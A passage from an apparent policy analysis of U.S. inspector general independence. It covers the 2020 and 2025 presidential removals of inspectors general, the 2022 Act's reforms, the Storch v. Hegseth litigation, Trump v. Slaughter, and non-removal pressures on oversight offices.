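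Fox did not name the agency, and its inspector general might describe the exchange differently. But the problem he described is plausible, because inspectors general have waited months for access to secret programs and the law does not extend the 14 days when an agency is slow to answer. An inspector general who calls a complaint credible on thin evidence invites the criticism that Atkinson received. If he does not call it credible, the complainant must ask the DNI for directions and may wait as long as the whistleblower did in 2025.

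Fox cited the case in support of the Parity Act, a bill that would give his office criminal investigators. Those investigators might discourage an agency from hiding records, but the bill would not lengthen the 14-day period or set a deadline for the DNI's directions.

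## The removals of 2020

Over six weeks in April and May 2020, President Trump removed or sought to replace five officials who ran inspector general offices. He dismissed the Senate-confirmed inspectors general of the intelligence community and the State Department. He replaced the temporary heads of the offices at Defense and Transportation. He also announced a successor to the temporary head at Health and Human Services, but she kept running the office.

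The law allowed all of these actions. Trump said openly that he had dismissed the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, over the Ukraine complaint. His motives in the other cases are less certain. The circumstantial evidence is strongest in the case of Glenn Fine, who lost his job as acting inspector general of the Defense Department a week after he was chosen to oversee more than $2 trillion in pandemic spending.

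| Official | Agency | Position | What Trump did | Temporary replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | Intelligence community | Confirmed | Dismissed him (notice on 3 April) | Thomas Monheim |
| Glenn Fine | Defense | Temporary | Replaced him (6 April) | Sean O'Donnell |
| Christi Grimm | Health and Human Services | Temporary | Announced a nominee for her post (1 May) | None |
| Steve Linick | State | Confirmed | Dismissed him (notice on 15 May) | Stephen Akard |
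| Mitch Behm | Transportation | Temporary | Replaced him (15 May) | Howard Elliott |

Bill McCarthy (2020) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact counted five removals or replacements. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, counted four, presumably because Grimm stayed in charge.

### The law in April 2020

The Inspector General Act of 1978 let the President remove a confirmed inspector general for any reason, but he had to give both houses of Congress his reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand. A separate statute gave the intelligence community's inspector general nearly identical protection, with notice going to the two intelligence committees.

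The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) traces how Congress adopted this rule. The Justice Department objected in the 1970s that even a duty to explain a removal would improperly restrict the President. The House took the duty out of its bill, but the Senate put it back. The Senate committee did not require the President to have "cause" but expected him to have some reason beyond wanting to be rid of an inspector general whose work embarrassed the executive. Congress did not write that expectation into the statute.

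At first the President could remove an inspector general and explain why afterward. In 2008 Congress required 30 days' advance notice so that members could object in time. The House's earlier version of the 2008 act also included seven-year terms and nine permitted grounds for removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020), the Senate rejected both because a panel convened by the head of GAO had raised concerns about for-cause protection. Some feared that such protection would isolate inspectors general from their agencies.

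Acting inspectors general had even less protection. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 gave the President wide discretion over who temporarily filled a Senate-confirmed post and did not expressly stop him from replacing one acting official with another.

### Reagan and Obama

On the day he took office in 1981, President Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general. Members of both parties objected. The dispute faded after he renominated five of them, but L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House subcommittee that examined the removals, thought they had done lasting harm. He said they created a perception that inspectors general were like political appointees, who expect to leave when the administration changes. Later presidents kept their predecessors' inspectors general in place at each transition until 2025.

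President Obama removed one inspector general, Gerald Walpin of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which oversees AmeriCorps. The White House planned to offer Walpin a chance to resign first, according to an email of 5 June 2009 posted by the House Oversight Committee (2012). He refused to resign. On 11 June Obama told Congress that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Walpin, whom he put on paid leave.

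Walpin had investigated Kevin Johnson, the mayor of Sacramento and a friend of Obama's. Within days of the notice, the White House gave senators fuller reasons. Its lawyer wrote that Walpin had appeared "confused" and "disoriented", Courthouse News reported. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, then accepted that the administration had followed it (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Lieberman Comments on Walpin Firing*). Two senior Republicans, Darrell Issa and Chuck Grassley, argued in the House Oversight Committee's *Update and Supplement to the Initial Report* (2010) that politics still appeared to have played a role.

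Walpin sued to get his job back, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in January 2011. The judges found that Obama's statement of lost confidence met the "minimal statutory mandate" to give reasons. They also held that paid leave was not removal, because the statute delayed an inspector general's removal for 30 days but did not entitle him to keep working during that time.

Walpin had asked for mandamus, which courts grant only to enforce clear legal duties, so another kind of lawsuit might have gone differently. But after 2011 a president who used Obama's wording and put an inspector general on leave could expect to win in court.

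### Michael Atkinson

Late on Friday, 3 April 2020, Trump wrote to the intelligence committees that it was "vital" to have the fullest confidence in inspectors general and that he no longer had that confidence in Atkinson. NPR's *President Trump fires Intelligence Community Inspector General Michael Atkinson* (2020) reported that the removal would take effect "30 days from today". *Trump suggests firing watchdog was payback for impeachment* (Jalonick, Freking and Riechmann, 2020) cited officials who said Atkinson learned of the removal that night and went on leave immediately. Monheim, a career lawyer who was general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over as acting inspector general.

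On 8 April, three Republican and five Democratic senators, led by Grassley, asked Trump for detailed reasons by 13 April. Their letter appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Following ICIG Removal, Peters Joins Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence* (2020). The 30 days ran out on 3 May without an official reply. Grassley wrote again on 18 May, and the White House (2020) answered on 26 May, more than three weeks after Atkinson's removal took effect. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, defended the President's authority but made no specific complaint about Atkinson's work.

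Congress intended the 30-day notice period to give members time to change a president's mind. In Atkinson's case, it delayed only his formal departure. He lost control of his cases on the first night, and Monheim was already running the office while senators waited for an answer. Even if the senators had persuaded Trump to relent, he would have had to bring Atkinson back, which is harder than leaving him in place.

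#### Trump's explanation

Trump gave reporters a fuller explanation than he gave Congress. On 4 April, a reporter asked him whether Atkinson had simply been doing his job when he took the complaint to Congress. "I thought he did a terrible job," Trump replied, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. He said Atkinson had brought Congress a "fake report", called him "not a big Trump fan" and complained that Atkinson had never come to see him. He also said he had an "absolute right" to make the decision.

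Attorney General William Barr offered another justification in a television interview on 9 April, saying that Atkinson had ignored the Justice Department's guidance on the complaint. The chairmen of the House intelligence and judiciary committees replied in *Schiff, Nadler Call for Inspector General to Review Attorney General Barr's Comments* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2020) that Atkinson had accepted the department's opinion as binding while disagreeing with it. He had told the committees that a complaint existed but had not revealed its contents. The acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, had testified that Atkinson handled the matter "by the book".

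Barr's account does not fit the record well, because the Justice Department's opinion addressed whether the DNI had to forward the complaint, not whether Atkinson had to report an unresolved dispute.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Trump of retaliation the same night Trump announced Atkinson's dismissal (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the President's retaliation*, 2020). Atkinson also said he believed he had lost Trump's confidence for carrying out his legal duties.

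The evidence of motive is unusually direct. Trump himself linked the dismissal to the complaint. In a letter of 12 June, the White House (2020) referred Grassley to Trump's public remarks instead of giving another reason.

The record of the call largely supported the complaint, so Trump was wrong to call the complaint "fake." His defenders could describe the dismissal as a judgment about performance, since Atkinson had not asked to see the record, but Trump dismissed him for work that had embarrassed the President. The Senate committee had hoped in 1978 to discourage such dismissals, but Congress had not made them illegal.

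### Glenn Fine

Fine had spent 11 years as the Justice Department's inspector general, and in that job he investigated President Bush's surveillance program. He joined the defense inspector general's office in 2015 and had run it since 2016. President Obama nominated him twice for the permanent job, but the Senate never confirmed him. His time as acting inspector general ran out in late 2017, but he kept doing the work as principal deputy inspector general.

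Trump removed him from pandemic oversight without dismissing him from the government.

1. In late March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which provided more than $2 trillion in emergency aid. The act created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general, to oversee the spending. The head of CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, would choose its chair from the inspectors general of nine agencies, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Independent Inspectors General Are Essential for a Lawful Federal Government*.

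2. On 30 March the head of CIGIE, Michael Horowitz, chose Fine. Although Fine did not hold the title of inspector general, he qualified because he was doing the job at the Defense Department.

3. In early April the White House nominated Jason Abend as defense inspector general. The Vacancies Act's time limits had expired, so Trump could not simply name a new acting inspector general. The nomination made the act apply again, as O'Connell explained for Brookings.

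4. On 6 April Trump made Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, acting inspector general at Defense as well.

5. Fine returned to his ordinary duties as principal deputy. He no longer headed an inspector general's office, so he could not chair the committee or serve on it. A spokesperson for his office confirmed that he had left the committee, according to Michigan Public's *In Another Pushback Against Oversight, Trump Removes Pandemic Inspector General*.

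Congress had let Horowitz choose the chair, but Trump could undo that choice by changing who held a temporary job at another agency. The Defense Department also got an acting inspector general, O'Donnell, who had to run two offices. O'Connell described him as "stretched very thin".

The New York City Bar Association argued that Trump should have given Congress 30 days' notice about Fine. O'Connell concluded that the requirement did not cover acting inspectors general or deputies doing the job while it was vacant. Her reading is more convincing because Fine had never held the Senate-confirmed office from which the President would have had to remove him.

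#### What the timing suggests

Trump gave no official reason for replacing Fine. He told reporters that he didn't think he had ever met Fine, suggested that he was clearing out officials from the Obama years and mentioned "reports of bias", according to the Washington Examiner's *The chopping block*. But Fine had also served as an inspector general under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, as law professor David Sklansky noted in an interview with Stanford Law School.

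Democrats called the move an attack on oversight of the relief money. The timing supports them, since Fine had run the defense office for more than three years under Trump and lost the job seven days after Horowitz chose him. Trump had also objected to another of the CARES Act's safeguards when he signed it on 27 March. The act required a new special inspector general for pandemic recovery to tell Congress if an agency unreasonably refused to provide information. Trump wrote that he would not allow such reports without presidential supervision.

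The administration had a legitimate reason to nominate a defense inspector general, because the post had lacked a confirmed one since Obama's second term. Abend was also one of several nominees the White House put forward in early 2020. But Trump could have nominated Abend and left Fine in charge until the Senate voted. Instead he replaced Fine with O'Donnell, who already had another full-time job.

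The chairmanship is the most plausible explanation for that decision, but this is an inference. Trump never said so, and no public document shows that he replaced Fine to get him off the committee. The bar association overstated the point when it said that his removal from the committee was the only effect of the change, since Fine also lost control of the defense inspector general's office.

### Christi Grimm and Mitch Behm

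Grimm had worked in the health department's office of inspector general since 1999 and had led it temporarily since January 2020. In early April, her office published a survey of 323 hospitals, which reported severe shortages of COVID-19 tests and other supplies. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, Trump suggested at a briefing on 6 April that she was politically biased. He later called the report "Another Fake Dossier" on Twitter.

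On 1 May Trump announced that he would nominate Jason Weida, a federal prosecutor, as the department's permanent inspector general. He did not name an acting replacement for Grimm, and she was still doing the job that summer, although news organizations widely reported that he had removed her. Trump's statements about the report were hostile, and he may have chosen a nominee because of it, but the post was vacant and any president would have needed to fill it.

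Behm, the deputy inspector general at the Transportation Department, had been acting inspector general since February, after his Senate-confirmed predecessor retired. On 15 May Trump gave the temporary job to Elliott, who headed the department's agency for pipelines and hazardous materials. The Vacancies Act's time limits had not expired, so Trump could replace Behm without first sending the Senate a nominee.

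Behm had inherited a review of whether Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao favored Kentucky, which her husband, Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell, represented. The review gave critics a reason to suspect the motive for replacing Behm, but no public evidence shows that Trump or Chao wanted to influence it, and there is less evidence of motive here than in any of the other cases. Behm was also listed as a member of the pandemic committee, so Trump had now replaced the acting heads of two offices represented on it.

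### Steve Linick

Linick had been the State Department's inspector general since 2013. On 15 May Trump wrote to Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. McCarthy found that the letter matched the one about Atkinson. On 18 May Trump told reporters that he didn't know Linick and had acted at the request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo.

That makes Pompeo's motive more important than Trump's. News organizations reported that Linick was investigating Pompeo's decision to bypass Congress on an arms sale to Saudi Arabia. He was also examining whether Pompeo had used a staff member for personal errands. House Democrats suspected retaliation. Pompeo denied it and said he had not known that Linick was investigating him. A CNN report that McCarthy consulted cited a source who said Pompeo had refused to cooperate with the arms-sale inquiry. If so, he must have known about at least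 that inquiry.

In June the department's under secretary for management, Brian Bulatao, wrote that the specific reasons for Linick's removal concerned a leak. In September 2019 a news website had described a draft of one of Linick's reports, citing sources involved in the investigation. Bulatao said Linick had agreed to refer the leak to CIGIE but instead asked Fine, then running the defense inspector general's office, to look into it. Linick then refused to give the department a copy of Fine's report.

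Fine's staff had not identified anyone in Linick's office as the source of the leak. Bulatao objected that they had relied on interviews and official email, which could miss someone who used a personal account or an intermediary. He also complained that Linick had discussed the draft with Fine before the leak, which made Fine a possible witness in his own inquiry.

These were real concerns about Linick's judgment, because an official whose office is under suspicion should not choose the investigator and then withhold the result. But the department had known about the arrangement for months before Pompeo asked for his dismissal.

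Bulatao also pointed out that Linick had sent a draft to his personal Gmail account eight times in six days. This can't have been a reason for the dismissal, because the department learned of it only on 2 June. The evidence does not prove retaliation, but a secretary under investigation should not have recommended the dismissal.

### Three weaknesses in the law

On 18 May Trump defended the removals as routine and said that every president had probably removed more inspectors general than he had. Reagan removed more, but Obama removed only one. The Congressional Research Service names no removals by the presidents between them, though it warns that some inspectors general may have resigned under threat.

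#### Vague reasons

Grassley did not dispute that the President could remove inspectors general, but he argued that lost confidence, without further explanation, was not a sufficient reason under the law. He cited the Senate committee's report on the 2008 act, which said that advance notice should prevent removals for political reasons. Grassley had raised similar concerns about Walpin's removal in 2009, so his objection was not partisan. Susan Collins, a Republican who co-wrote the 2008 act, agreed that Trump had not given the justification the act required for removing Linick.

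The White House answered that Trump had used language similar to Obama's, which the appeals court had accepted. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the President was entitled to judge an inspector general's performance.

On the law as written, the White House had the better argument. Before passing the 2008 act, Congress considered listing the permitted reasons for removal and decided against it. But Grassley was right that the notices were of little use. Trump sent nearly the same letter about two officials who had done very different things, and neither version gave Congress a claim it could check. The Congressional Research Service found that such removals might meet the statute's strict requirements without serving the purpose Congress intended.

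#### Leave during the notice period

The White House defended paid leave by citing a sentence in the 1978 Act that allowed other lawful personnel actions during the notice period. At the State Department, leave stopped Linick's work and also made it harder for him to answer the accusations against him while Congress was considering them. The department ended his physical access on 15 May and told him not to contact his former staff about official matters without permission. Shortly before he testified to Congress, he texted his deputy to ask for Fine's report on the leak, and the department later cited the request as misconduct.

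#### The choice of replacement

The law required presidents to nominate inspectors general without regard to politics and for relevant skills, such as auditing or investigation. O'Connell observed that neither rule applied to acting inspectors general. Akard and Elliott were both political appointees in the departments they were assigned to oversee.

In his letter of 18 May (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 2020), Grassley warned that the two men reportedly planned to keep those jobs. They would still report to the secretary while having access to confidential inquiries and whistleblowers' identities. The White House replied that both were well qualified and would consult ethics officials. Their qualifications do not remove the conflict, because each man would be investigating his own boss.

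Each weakness needed its own remedy. A rule requiring detailed reasons would not have helped Fine or Behm, because the President didn't have to notify Congress about either of them. Restricting the choice of acting officials could have protected their offices, but it would not have kept Atkinson at work for his last 30 days. Members of Congress made at least nine distinct proposals on removal in 2019 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In 2022 Congress required presidents to give detailed, case-specific reasons and narrowed their choice of acting replacements, as Lawfare recounts.

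## Legal protection against removal and pressure

The President can remove a Senate-confirmed inspector general for almost any reason, as long as he gives Congress 30 days' notice and explains the decision. In January 2025 President Trump removed at least 17 inspectors general without notice, including the defense inspector general, Robert Storch. A federal judge called the violation "obvious" but refused to reinstate the eight who sued.

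Congress may now have little room to give inspectors general stronger protection against removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices struck down a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for neglect, misconduct or similar causes. The case did not involve inspectors general, but its reasoning makes a similar limit on removing them hard to defend.

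Officials can also pressure inspectors general without removing them. They have investigated an inspector general's office, withheld money from the council of inspectors general, changed the rules for complaints and reportedly placed an agency head's adviser on an inspector general's staff.

### What each protection can prevent

Congress can protect an inspector general's job in four ways.

| Protection | What it requires | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
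|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The President tells Congress before a removal takes effect | A removal that surprises Congress | A removal that Congress does not resist |
| Stated reasons | The President explains the removal in writing | A removal with no explanation | A removal for a bad reason that he is willing to state |
| For-cause protection | The President may act only on listed grounds, such as neglect of duty | A removal over policy or politics, if a court enforces the rule | A removal on a listed ground that he can plausibly allege |
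| Court remedy | A judge can order reinstatement or back pay | A lasting violation of the other rules | The loss of control while the case is pending |

Suppose an inspector general is three weeks from finishing a report that will embarrass the President. If the President gives 30 days' notice and keeps her in office during that time, she can finish the report, and senators have time to press him to change his mind. Requiring him to state reasons won't stop him, because he can write that he wants someone with different priorities. For-cause protection might, since he would have to accuse her of something the law lists as grounds for removal. But if he ignores the rules altogether, she would have to sue, and her successor may control the report for months before a judge rules.

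Congress requires notice and stated reasons for removing defense and intelligence inspectors general, but it has not given them for-cause protection. It also has not specified what a court should do when a president ignores the notice requirement.

### The 2022 Act

Congress passed the Securing Inspector General Independence Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General* (Goldsmith, 2025) describes the act as mainly a response to Trump's first-term removals. The act addressed all three weaknesses those removals had exposed.

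The President must now give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general. Saying only that the President has lost confidence in the inspector general, which satisfied an appeals court in 2011, would no longer be enough.

The Act also lets the President put an inspector general on paid leave during the 30-day notice period only if he determines that the person's presence threatens people, evidence, government property or other "legitimate Government interests". The last ground is broad, and the President himself decides whether it applies, but he must report that determination to Congress, which he did not have to do in 2020.

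The third change limits who can become acting inspector general. The inspector general's "first assistant", normally a senior career official in the same office, takes over by default. The President may choose someone else only if that person is either another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general office who served for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

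| What happened in 2020 | Under the 2022 rules |
|---|---|
| Trump sent nearly identical letters about Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick | He would have had to give specific reasons, but could still have removed both |
| Atkinson and Linick went on leave at once | Trump would have had to find that their presence was a threat |
| Two political appointees, Stephen Akard and Howard Elliott, took over at State and Transportation | Neither would have been eligible |
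| Sean O'Donnell, another agency's inspector general, replaced Glenn Fine at Defense | O'Donnell would still have been eligible |

The Act would therefore have helped the offices at State and Transportation most and Fine much less, although the circumstantial evidence of a political motive was strongest in his case.

#### Which intelligence offices it covers

Congress put the new rules on giving reasons for removing inspectors general and on placing them on leave into the Inspector General Act of 1978, which covers those at the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office. The inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA have their own statutes, so they have the same protections only where Congress has added matching language to those statutes.

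The limits on acting officials modify the general law on vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts, so they probably apply to both of those offices. If so, Trump could not name Thomas Monheim to replace Atkinson as acting inspector general today, because Monheim did not work for an inspector general. The limits do not apply to the inspectors general of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who don't need Senate confirmation.

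### The removals of January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, his personnel office emailed at least 17 inspectors general that he had removed them. The two-sentence emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The agencies then cut off their inspectors general from devices, computer networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

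Storch, a former inspector general of the NSA, had held the defense post since late 2022. Christi Grimm, whom Trump had tried to replace at Health and Human Services in 2020, also lost her job. Hannibal Ware of the Small Business Administration, who chaired CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, lost his too. Ware replied that the emails were not legally sufficient to dismiss Senate-confirmed officials.

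Trump defended the removals the next night as "a very common thing to do". He said he did not know the people involved but had heard that some were unfair or were not doing the job. Reagan's removals in 1981 are the closest precedent, but the law then did not require advance notice. Goldsmith points out that Obama, Trump in his first term, and Biden each followed the notice requirement then in force when they removed inspectors general.

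The removals did not meet the 2022 Act's notice requirement, because Trump gave Congress no notice. They almost certainly did not meet its requirement for substantive, case-specific reasons either. Goldsmith allows that "changing priorities" could be called a substantive rationale, but the same two words for every official are hardly case-specific. The Act's limits on leave did not apply, because Trump treated the removals as immediate and left no period in which leave would have been an issue.

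The limits on acting officials seem to have had more effect. Goldsmith predicted that they would be the part of the Act with "real bite", because the law would put a senior career official in charge of each office. At the Defense Department, Steven Stebbins became acting inspector general and spent much of 2025 investigating Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal. His office published findings against Hegseth less than a year after Storch's removal. One office is weak evidence, but those findings would have been much less likely under a political appointee from Hegseth's staff.

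Those limits apply only until the Senate confirms a successor. Between March and May 2025 Trump nominated new inspectors general for four of the agencies whose former inspectors general were suing him. One nominee, Cheryl Mason, is now inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs and chairs CIGIE. Inspectors general may still contradict the president who appointed them. Platte Moring, Trump's appointee at the Defense Department, signed the 2026 report that contradicted parts of the administration's account of the war with Iran.

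The 30-day notice period gives Congress a chance to object, but it is useful only if members want to use it. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pressed the Obama White House and the first Trump White House for detailed reasons, said there might be good reasons for the removals but that Trump had not given the required notice. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said that many of the inspectors general needed replacing, though there might be a process to follow. Goldsmith called this "weak stuff" and doubted that the Republican Congress would do much more.

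### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the removed inspectors general, led by Storch, sued on 12 February 2025. They asked the court to declare that their removals had no legal effect and that they were still in office, to stop the government from obstructing their work, and to award back pay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | Trump removes the inspectors general |
| 12 February 2025 | Eight of them sue |
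| 14 February 2025 | Judge Ana Reyes declines to issue an emergency order |
| 27 March 2025 | She hears argument on reinstatement |
| 24 September 2025 | She refuses reinstatement and pauses the case |
| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court decides *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| 20 July 2026 | Reyes sets the first steps toward a decision on the remaining claims |

#### The September 2025 opinion

Reyes had little doubt that Trump had broken the statute, because he had neither notified Congress first nor given the kind of rationale the 2022 Act requires. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) quotes her conclusion and her view that the inspectors general "deserved better from their government".

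Judge Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general because they had not shown irreparable harm, an injury that a later award of money could not repair. Courts normally require this showing before they order someone to act. Even if the notice requirement was constitutional, Reyes wrote, the plaintiffs had lost only 30 days in their jobs. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required letter and lawfully remove them a month later.

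At the March hearing, she had also raised the problem that Trump might place the inspectors general on leave as soon as they returned. She had said she was uncomfortable letting him break the law without consequence.

Reyes found that the removals violated the statute, but she did not decide whether the statute is constitutional. Legis1 therefore goes slightly too far in describing her opinion as a ruling that the removals were unlawful. She also left open whether the plaintiffs should get back pay. She wrote that the precedents limiting the President's removal power were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", and wanted to see what the Supreme Court would do in *Slaughter*.

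The two sides filed a joint report two weeks after the *Slaughter* decision. Reyes then told them to request a conference by 3 August 2026 about their coming motions for summary judgment, in which each side asks to win without a trial. As of late July 2026, 18 months after the removals, the docket listed no appeal from the September ruling.

#### What the ruling does to the notice requirement

The opinion leaves the notice requirement very weak. Congress protected inspectors general for only 30 days, so the court treated the loss of those days as a minor injury. A president who ignores the rule may owe some money but can keep the replacement inspector general in office. If a court limited back pay to the notice period, the eight plaintiffs would receive a total of 240 days' pay, about two-thirds of one person's annual salary.

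The ruling follows ordinary principles, and it is hard to fault Reyes for applying them. But the lost working days of the inspectors general, who had standing to sue, were the smaller part of the damage. Congress required notice so that its members could object before a removal took effect, and back pay for the inspectors general does not restore that chance.

For-cause protection would have made the plaintiffs' case much stronger, because Trump could not have lawfully removed them by sending a letter and waiting a month. Whether Congress may provide this protection is a constitutional question.

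### For-cause protection after Slaughter

The Constitution specifies who appoints senior officials but not who may remove them. In *Myers v. United States* in 1926, the Supreme Court held that the President could remove a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988, it upheld similar protection for an independent counsel, a temporary prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

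Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of the permitted causes. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President. Because other officials exercise that power on his behalf, Roberts argued, the President must be able to remove them at will, or voters could not hold him responsible for what they do. The three dissenting justices answered that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

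The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* did not define the limits of executive power. It said that some offices might not exercise executive power at all, and it left the question of removal protection for certain specialized courts to another case. The same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who are supervised by an official below the President.

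#### The case against protecting inspectors general

The position of inspectors general depends largely on that last group. Goldsmith thinks they are probably inferior officers, because the 1978 Act places them under the general supervision of their agency heads. But the Court has described *Morrison* as protecting only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Goldsmith doubts that inspectors general qualify, because they can open inquiries into anything their agency does, serve indefinitely, and set policy for audits and investigations.

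Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, also supported the government in Storch's case. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* argued that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" and that the narrow exceptions don't apply to inspectors general. America First Legal, the conservative group that helped file the brief, added that a victory for the plaintiffs would make executive officials less accountable. Florida and Tennessee also supported the government, while a group of senators supported the inspectors general.

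The accountability argument against removal protections has some merit. An inspector general can damage an official's career and tie up an agency's staff for months, and voters can't remove one. If the President can't either, it is unclear who answers for an inspector general who does the job badly.

#### The case for protecting them

The best argument for legal limits on removing inspectors general is that they exercise little executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* that an agency uses such power when it executes a congressional mandate "against private parties". The FTC, the agency in that case, writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Inspectors general mostly examine the government, and agencies may ignore their recommendations.

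This argument is weaker for the defense inspector general, whose investigators make arrests, which are plainly executive acts. If Congress gives the intelligence community's inspector general the same power, it will also weaken any future claim that that office deserves protection from removal.

The accountability argument can also be answered. An inspector general's job is partly to tell Congress what the executive branch would prefer to hide. If the President can dismiss inspectors general for doing that well, they are accountable to the wrong person for that part of the job. But the majority in *Slaughter* rejected a similar defense of independent agencies, and a court would probably strike down for-cause protection for a Senate-confirmed inspector general.

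Congress might have more success protecting the inspectors general of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, even though these officials, whom their agency heads appoint, are less independent. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers appointed by department heads, and it did not overrule those decisions in *Slaughter*. For-cause protection could stop an agency director from dismissing the agency's inspector general at will. The Court left open whether the President could then remove the inspector general directly.

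#### Whether the notice requirement survives

The notice requirement does not limit the President's reasons for removal, so *Slaughter* does not settle whether it is valid. Goldsmith, writing before the decision, expected the Court to treat any congressional limit on removal as invalid. The opinion gives that prediction some support. Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably let the President remove some officials only for certain causes "and through certain processes", and the Court rejected the argument as a whole.

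One argument for the constitutionality of the notice requirement is that a president who follows it can still remove an inspector general. The 2022 Act gives Congress an explanation and a month to object, whereas the postmaster law in *Myers* let the Senate block a removal. Presidents of both parties followed the requirement before 2025, although the Justice Department objected to an early version in the 1970s.

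A court could also strike down the waiting period but uphold the duty to explain. The waiting period is harder to defend after *Slaughter* because it forces the President to keep an official he no longer trusts. The duty to explain does not limit his power to remove, and a court could let him meet it on the day of the removal. Congress would still receive his reasons, but it would not have time to act on them before the official was removed.

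The limits on acting inspectors general have stronger legal support. Goldsmith cites Justice Department opinions accepting that a rule passed by Congress overrides the President's authority to fill a post temporarily. Those opinions predate the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, which enlarged the President's exclusive powers, but Goldsmith doubts that the decision changes their conclusion.

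Congress therefore has more control over what follows a removal than over the removal itself. The Senate can refuse to confirm a weak successor. Until the Senate confirms someone, the law requires a career official or another inspector general to run the office.

### Pressure without removal

An official who wants less scrutiny from an inspector general may not need to dismiss anyone. The 2022 Act did not require notice to Congress for any of the measures below.

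#### Investigating the investigator

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the work of his inspector general, John Helgerson, whose office had written a report criticizing the agency's interrogation program. Hayden assigned it to Robert Deitz, a lawyer on his own staff. CIA officers had complained that Helgerson's investigations were slow and unfair. Early in 2008 Helgerson agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his office and an official to check the quality of its work.

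The complaints may well have been justified, since an officer under investigation can wait years for a result, and the agreed changes were reasonable in themselves. The problem was that Hayden's lawyer conducted the inquiry into Helgerson, whose job was to examine Hayden's agency. An inspector general in that position has reason to consider the director's reaction before opening another sensitive case, even if nobody threatens to remove them.

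#### Money

The White House budget office's hold on CIGIE's funds in September 2025 affected even inspectors general with their own budget accounts, because their offices share services that CIGIE provides. The hold also took down oversight.gov, the site that collects inspector general reports. The budget office restored the funding in November, according to Legis1.

The interruption made existing reports harder to find. A longer hold would probably do more harm to small offices than to the defense inspector general, whose large staff depends less on shared services.

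#### Rules for complaints

On 30 September 2025, Hegseth told senior officers that he was overhauling the department's inspector general process, which he said people had turned into a weapon. He promised to end frivolous, repeated and anonymous complaints, and long waits for the people accused.

His argument was reasonable. A complaint can delay an officer's promotion for months, and many complaints lead nowhere, as most of the intelligence community inspector general's recent investigations did. A deadline for an early decision could help both the accused and a complainant who wants to know whether anyone is investigating.

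Restricting anonymous complaints is a much worse idea. A junior employee often has no other safe way to accuse a superior, and an inspector general can test an anonymous tip before opening an investigation. House Oversight Democrats (2025) demanded documents from Hegseth that November and quoted experts who called the overhaul "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". Newhouse found similar fears among good-government groups.

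A Secretary probably also lacks the authority to dictate how the statutory inspector general handles ordinary complaints, because his direct control over that office covers only work involving certain secrets. His orders bind the armed services' own inspectors general more firmly. The overhaul looked worse because the defense inspector general's office was still investigating Hegseth when he announced it.

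#### Staff

In 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard reportedly placed one of her advisers in the office of the intelligence community's inspector general. That office received an urgent-concern complaint about her in May of that year.

Staff in the inspector general's office see confidential complaints. An adviser there who owes the job to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) might never open a case file, but an intelligence employee deciding whether to report the DNI cannot know that and may stay silent.

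According to Legis1, some other inspector general offices now also employ political appointees as managers, a departure from past practice. Even if they are excellent auditors, appointees who hope for another political job may want to avoid embarrassing the people who could offer it.

#### Vacancies

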